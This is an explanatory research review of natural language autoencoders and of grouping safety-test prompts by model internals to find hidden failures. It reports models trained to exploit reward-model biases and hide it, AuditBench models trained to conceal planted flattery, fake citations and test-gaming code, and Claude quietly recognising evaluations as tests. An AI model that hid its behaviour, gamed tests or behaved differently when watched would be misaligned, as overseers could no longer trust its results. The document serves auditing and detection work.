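A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation directly, without first breaking it into features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. The method has four steps:

1. Take the activation vector for one token, from a middle or later layer.
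2. Give it to a copy of the model, the verbaliser, which writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only that text to another copy, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the vector.
4. Train the reconstructor to get closer to the original vector, and reward the verbaliser for text that makes this possible.

The researchers measured success by the share of the variation in the activations that the text preserves. If guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.50, and rebuilding the activation from the text gives 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 70%. Their NLAs reached 60% to 80%.

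This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of ordinary passages. In early experiments without this stage, some of the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

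#### True themes and false details

The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

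These checks cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to test, but editing the explanation can help. In one example, a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, rebuilt the activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. Odd answers became much more common, so the explanation had captured something that affected the answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

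A tester could label a cluster this way by running an NLA on each of its prompts and looking for themes that recur across them but not across a random group of the same size. The random group is essential because a verbaliser produces a plausible explanation for any activation. The compute needed would also limit the exercise, since each explanation is about 500 tokens long and covers only one token of the prompt.

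#### An audit with no list of behaviours

One experiment tested discovery more directly. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit 47 supposed biases in the models that score answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide this. Another model then investigated it with various tools, and succeeded if it found the common cause of the first model's odd behaviours.

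The investigator could use an NLA to find that cause without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. Their features revealed individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. This is evidence against SAEs being good at finding unknown concepts, although the SAE in this experiment had been trained on general text. In earlier work, an SAE trained on the altered model's own data had led investigators to the answer.

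An NLA trained on a later layer found specific biases but missed their common cause. When the investigator could search the model's early training data, it found the incriminating documents almost immediately without an NLA.

### Recognising a test without saying so

NLAs also distinguish between cases that lists of harms group together. A model might refuse to blackmail someone because it objects to blackmail, or because it suspects that the scenario is a test. Both refusals would count as a pass under the same harm category, but only the first is good evidence of how the model will behave with real users.

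Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random tokens of Claude's responses and had another model check whether any explanation referred to a test. They compared how often one did with how often Claude voiced the suspicion itself.

On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations showed signs of test awareness in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced that awareness. It voiced awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, the blackmail scenario. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

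The 50-token rule makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. If the checker wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss real awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed, probably because the relevant sentences were a small part of a long response.

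Comparisons between conditions are more convincing. When the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness was the same or lower in all eleven, although some of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

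A tester could use the model's internals to split each harm category into prompts that the model seems to recognise as tests and prompts that it doesn't, then compare the failure rates. If the model behaves much better on the recognised ones, the category's overall score probably makes the model look safer than it is. Each group would include prompts from different harm categories, but its meaning would still be easy to understand.

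### A change of priorities at Anthropic

The appeal of text over features is part of a wider shift. Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into breaking models down into components and explaining how they all interact, and more into work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks more tractable. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in its monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

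One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that models have misbehaved in serious ways, and the company needs to investigate the causes and explain them to the public. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where progress can be measured.

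Both teams now judge interpretability more by whether it solves a practical problem, and a cluster nobody can name could meet that standard. Neither team has shown that features or clusters are meaningless.

### What to do with a useful cluster that has no name

Suppose the forty hidden prompts form a stable cluster, and the model fails on half of them and on half of the new prompts that fall into the cluster. People have read all forty and models have suggested labels, but no label has correctly described new examples. The cluster is real and predicts failure, but people can't say what its prompts have in common.

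Engineers already use clusters like this in other parts of interpretability. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers by clustering the activations and fitting a separate calculation to each cluster. Learned weights then mostly discarded the clusters that gave poor readings. The clusters don't need names, because the quality of the readings is enough to judge whether the method works.

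The same is true of choosing which prompts to run. A tester with time for 100 of the 1,000 prompts could run the forty first and pick the other 60 at random. This would find about 22 of the 50 failures, compared with about five if all 100 were picked at random.

The gain is smaller if the aim is to estimate the overall failure rate. In a much larger pool with the same proportions, the most efficient sample of 100 would have about 11 prompts from the cluster and 89 from elsewhere. This would reduce the standard error from about 2.2 to 1.9 percentage points. The tester would also have to weight the results, since a plain average would give a failure rate of about 8% when the true rate is 5%.

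Regression tests are tests that developers repeat after every change to make sure an old fault hasn't returned. The forty prompts would work well for this, as long as the developers keep the prompts and not just the cluster's position among the activations. Retraining changes the activations, so the old position may mean nothing in the new model.

A fixed list of forty prompts is easy to overfit, however, because the developers might train the model to refuse those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. If the cluster has a name, they could write a thousand new examples. Otherwise, they could run a large pool of new prompts through the old model and keep those that fall in the cluster, but this is slower and works only while they still have the old model.

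A policy on what a model may do has to be written in terms that staff, users and regulators can apply. "Refuse anything close to the centre of cluster 7" doesn't meet that requirement. A company could still use the cluster as an automatic filter, sending matching prompts to a stricter model or a human reviewer. But it couldn't explain to a user why the filter had stopped a harmless request, and it would have no principled way to decide which exceptions to allow.

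Developers can try to repair a fault by training the model on an unnamed cluster, but that would address the behaviour and not its cause. A named pattern can help them find the cause because it gives them something to search for, which a cluster number alone does not. For example, during testing, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had inferred, on slight evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

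A company could announce that its model fails on 50% of the prompts in cluster 7, but outsiders couldn't tell whether that mattered or whether a later fix had worked. If the company published the cluster's forty prompts, outsiders could check the failure rate on them, but every developer could also train on them. The public still wouldn't know what else the model gets wrong for the same reason.

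## What test would show that internal clusters find failures other methods miss?

The most direct test would group the same pool of safety prompts in four ways, by harm taxonomy, text embedding, activations and attributions, then compare the failures each grouping reveals. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Existing studies compare some of these methods, but on other tasks.

### The nearest comparisons

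*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) compares ways of finding faults planted in image classifiers. Its method runs k-means on loss gradients, transformed so that two test items are close if the same training examples influence both. In one benchmark, this method found 91% of the faults, while PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's activations, found 85%, and Domino, which uses an outside embedding, found 64%. But the gradient method also had the highest false discovery rate, at 15% against 7% for each of the others.

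The gradients had an advantage because they were computed from a loss that depends on the correct label. If the right answer is "cat", a classifier that gives it a probability of 0.98 has an error of 0.02, while one that gives it 0.1 has an error of 0.9 and a last-layer gradient about 45 times as large for the same activations. Mistakes are therefore already separated from correct answers before clustering starts. A safety tester would have to judge every answer before using this method, so the method would sort known failures rather than predict new ones. Attributions for a fixed target, such as the refusal openings described earlier, avoid this problem.

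*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) clustered 1,000 worked solutions to maths problems. Text embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or travel times. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, filtered to those related to step-by-step reasoning, grouped them by how the writer explained the steps. Using only the clusters' descriptions, a language model assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right SAE cluster and 42% to 98% to the right text cluster. So the two methods find different groups, but the SAE groups weren't clearly easier to describe. The features also came from a separate model that read the solutions, not from the one that wrote them.

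*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) compared how well raw activations and SAE features could be used to recognise groups of online comments, where people had defined the groups in advance. For comments that drew "disagree" reactions, SAE features worked slightly better with a simple classifier (83.0% against 81.0%), and raw activations worked better with a small neural network (85.8% against 82.2%). Neither was consistently better, and the study did not test whether either could be used to find a group that nobody had named.

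### A fair comparison

A fair test could work as follows:

1. Collect 6,000 prompts from varied sources, including ordinary requests as well as deliberate attacks. Set aside 5,000 at random for confirmation.
2. Sort the other 1,000 into 25 groups of 40 in five ways: by harm taxonomy, text embedding, activations, attributions and at random.
3. Fix the layer, token, target and other settings before anyone sees the answers. Allow each method the same amount of tuning on separate data.
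4. Run the prompts and have a judge score the answers without seeing the groups. Flag the groups with high failure rates.
5. Assign the 5,000 held-out prompts to the existing groups by a rule chosen in advance, and measure the failure rates again.
6. Ask people to describe the flagged groups, mixed with an equal number of unflagged ones. They see the prompts but not the failure rates or the sorting method.
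7. Have other people write new prompts from each description, along with close matches that don't fit it, and run both.

Equal group sizes matter because small groups reach extreme failure rates easily. Two failures give a group of five a 40% failure rate, while a group of 40 would need 16 failures to reach the same rate. But forcing groups to be equal can split a natural cluster or pad it with unrelated prompts. A tester could repeat the analysis with the clusters' natural sizes and compare each cluster with random groups of the same size.

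The held-out prompts and the newly written ones test different things:

| Held-out prompts in the group | New prompts from the description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail often | Fail often | A real failure mode with a good description |
| Fail often | Fail at the usual rate | The group predicts failure, but the description is wrong |
| Fail at the usual rate | Fail often | The person describing the group hit on a failure by luck or from experience |
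| Fail at the usual rate | Fail at the usual rate | The original result was probably chance |

The tester also needs a rule for deciding that another method missed a failure. One option is to check where the other method put the failing prompts from a confirmed group. If they are spread thinly across its groups, and none of its descriptions leads to the same failure, the method missed it. Running the group on a second model would help show whether the prompts are just harder than the rest. Automated red teaming writes its own prompts, so it needs a separate comparison with the same number of calls to the tested model.

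Running this test on an open model would be fairly cheap, because all five sortings use the same answers. The human work would cost more. Three people describing every group would write 375 descriptions, so there is good reason to have them describe only the flagged groups and an equal number of others.

### Why the failures need confirming

Suppose each prompt has an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance that a particular random group of 40 has six or more failures, at least three times the average rate, is about 1.4%. With 25 groups, the chance that at least one of them does is

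1 − (1 − 0.0139)²⁵ ≈ 0.30

A meaningless sorting will produce at least one group that looks alarming about 30% of the time. If a researcher tries four layers and the resulting groups are unrelated, that chance rises to about 75%. A permutation test like *FailureScope*'s can show that clusters are tighter than chance, but not that their failures recur on new prompts.

If the tester checks each flagged group on 40 new prompts and again requires six failures, the chance that any random group passes both times falls to about 0.5%. But the second check would also reject many real groups. A group with a true failure rate of 15% has a 57% chance of passing each time, so it has only about a 32% chance of passing both.

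Using more held-out prompts solves much of this problem. With 200 prompts and a threshold of 18 failures, a random group passes about 1% of the time, and a group with a true failure rate of 15% passes more than 99% of the time. The tester can then flag groups with only four failures at the start, since the second stage will remove nearly all the false alarms.

### Models with known answers

Nobody knows how many failure modes a method should find in an ordinary model. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a behaviour into a model and checking whether an investigator finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 planted behaviours include flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

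Each behaviour appears in four models, two of which learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The stricter method penalised confessions as well as rewarding silence.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, one of which was chat alone.

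| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Writing many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Answering many prompts from a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another model to generate many varied inputs, and none needed access to internals. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

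Five tools used the model's internals: SAE features, two kinds of steering, and two ways of translating activations into words. On models trained on documents with the milder method of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the same method, they made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stricter method, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

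SAE features helped in some cases. In one model sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the tools that used generated inputs reached 15. In another case, SAE features pointed to competitive programming formats, which were close to the planted habit of writing code that only passes the known tests. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool provides useful evidence but the agent fails to use it.

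The SAE may have been part of the problem. Its features came from the company Goodfire, as did those in the maths clustering experiment. Jiang, Sun and colleagues found descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their dictionary, and suggest that some are missing because Goodfire removed many harmful ones. A safety tester using the same dictionary might lack some of the most important features.

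#### Using planted behaviours to test clusters

AuditBench's models could be used to test whether prompts form useful clusters, though AuditBench itself doesn't test this. A tester could mix a few prompts that trigger a behaviour into a large pool, sort the pool with each of the five methods, and see which one groups those prompts together.

The test would need the original Llama model as a control. Prompts about AI legislation will probably cluster together in any model because they share a subject, so finding that cluster wouldn't show that the model's internals had revealed the planted scepticism. The model that gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic would be a better test case, because their requests can be about anything, like the forty hidden prompts. A text embedding might still pick up the word "Anthropic", so the tester should vary how users reveal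 where they work.

The tester also needs to check that the model actually shows the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B passed such a check. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did.

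#### How realistic are they?

A planted behaviour can be much easier or harder to find than one that arises in normal training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Even so, the training method greatly affected how easily tools could find a quirk from the activations. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training, which is more realistic.

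Crude training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models with planted quirks. A tool that turns activations into likely next words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A good tool could therefore perform poorly in a test because training had damaged the model.

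*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, so a method that finds planted behaviours still has to be shown to work on an unaltered model. A method that can't find planted behaviours, even in models that pass these checks, probably doesn't deserve much trust.

### Access, cost and changing groups

Sorting prompts by a model's internals requires the model's weights or the developer's help. An outside tester could give the developer a set of prompts and ask for each prompt's group number, without receiving any activations. The developer would have to commit to the groups before anyone judged the answers; otherwise it could choose the groups that made the results look best. But the tester couldn't easily check the groups, and the developer might train on the prompts. Using an open model's internals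 instead avoids both problems, but the groups then describe the open model rather than the one being tested.

Collecting activations takes little extra compute if the tester is already running the model. Attributions also need a backward pass for each target, and training an SAE for a large model is a substantial project. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with models that read the text, for detecting harmful answers from Qwen2.5 32B. The text readers were more accurate (0.995 and 0.996, where 1.0 is perfect, against 0.965 to 0.982 for the probes), but the probes took much less compute to run. All of them except one text reader had labelled training examples from the same source, so the result is weak evidence about discovering unknown failures. It does suggest that reading the text is a hard baseline to beat.

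Internal groups also change when the model changes. If group 7 contains poems in the old version and medical questions in the new one, comparing their failure rates doesn't show whether the model improved. Even if both contain poems, the new group may no longer include the prompts the model has learned to refuse, so its failure rate can rise even though the model has improved. A developer can track progress by running the old group's prompts on both versions, and can form new groups separately to look for new problems.

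### Who decides that a group is a harm?

Often a cluster describes a way of causing a harm that is already on the list, so the list doesn't need a new one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates hazards, such as violent crime, from attacks, such as role play. It judges answers by the AILuminate standard whether or not the prompt contains an attack. If a cluster of poems makes a model give bomb-making instructions, the hazard is still weapons, and poetry is the attack.

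A group is harder to judge when its answers pass the existing standard but still seem harmful. For example, flattery is one of AuditBench's planted behaviours, but none of AILuminate's twelve hazards covers it. Clustering can't determine whether flattery should count as a hazard, because that depends on how much it affects people and how much they mind.

The developer shouldn't decide this alone, since it has an interest in calling the behaviour a harmless quirk. Researchers who found the group may be too keen to call it a danger. A standards body with open membership, such as the MLCommons working group, seems better placed to decide, if it hears from the people affected. It would need example answers and a description that works on new prompts. The developer could still fix the behaviour without waiting for a new category.

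### Keeping the categories and sampling by group

A tester can keep reporting results by human category and use the internal groups to decide where to look more closely.

Suppose a pool has 10,000 fraud prompts, of which 1,000 belong to an internal group that failed often in a pilot test. The true failure rate is 40% in that group and 3% in the rest. The tester can afford 200 answers and takes 100 at random from each part, finding about 40 failures in the group and 3 elsewhere. The plain average would be 21.5%, so the tester weights each part by its share of the pool:

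0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 3% = 6.7%

This is the true failure rate for the fraud category. A simple random sample of 200 would find only about 13 failures.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of weighted estimate is unbiased for any grouping and any division of the budget, as long as every group gets at least one randomly chosen prompt. A meaningless cluster can therefore waste answers, but it can't bias the category's score. Two models' scores are also comparable even when their groups are entirely different, if the pool, the categories and the judge are the same.

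Some evidence suggests that internal clusters make sampling more efficient. In *AcTracer*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) clustered benchmark questions by a model's activations, then took more questions from clusters where the results were less certain. Their estimates of overall performance were the most accurate in 26 of 32 comparisons with existing methods. The accuracy of these estimates depended heavily on the settings. Always using eight clusters, instead of searching for a good number, increased the average error by 33% to 128%, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues point out that AcTracer doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, because it picks questions within each cluster to match the model's confidence levels instead of picking them at random.

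These were tests of knowledge, maths and programming. For safety, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) clustered safe prompts by their SAE features in six models, then assigned unsafe prompts to the nearest cluster. Most of the unsafe prompts fell into a few clusters. If unsafe answers are similarly concentrated, a small pilot could show which clusters the remaining tests should focus on. But the study measured which prompts were unsafe, not which ones made the model fail.

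In practice, a mixed test could work like this:

1. Give every category enough random prompts for a basic score, including rare harms that might not form a cluster.
2. Use a pilot to choose the three or four internal groups with the highest failure rates, and treat all the other prompts as one remaining group. Twelve categories and 25 groups would otherwise make 300 combinations, many of them nearly empty.
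3. Take extra prompts from the chosen groups within each category, and weight the results to get the category scores.
4. Combine each group's prompts across all the categories and confirm its failure rate on held-out prompts. This is the step that could reveal the forty hidden prompts.
5. Report the category scores for every model, with a separate list of the confirmed groups for each one.

The same sampling design would work with text clusters like those in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. Text clusters need no access to the model, so a tester could start with them and move to internal groups only if those led to more confirmed failures for the same number of answers.
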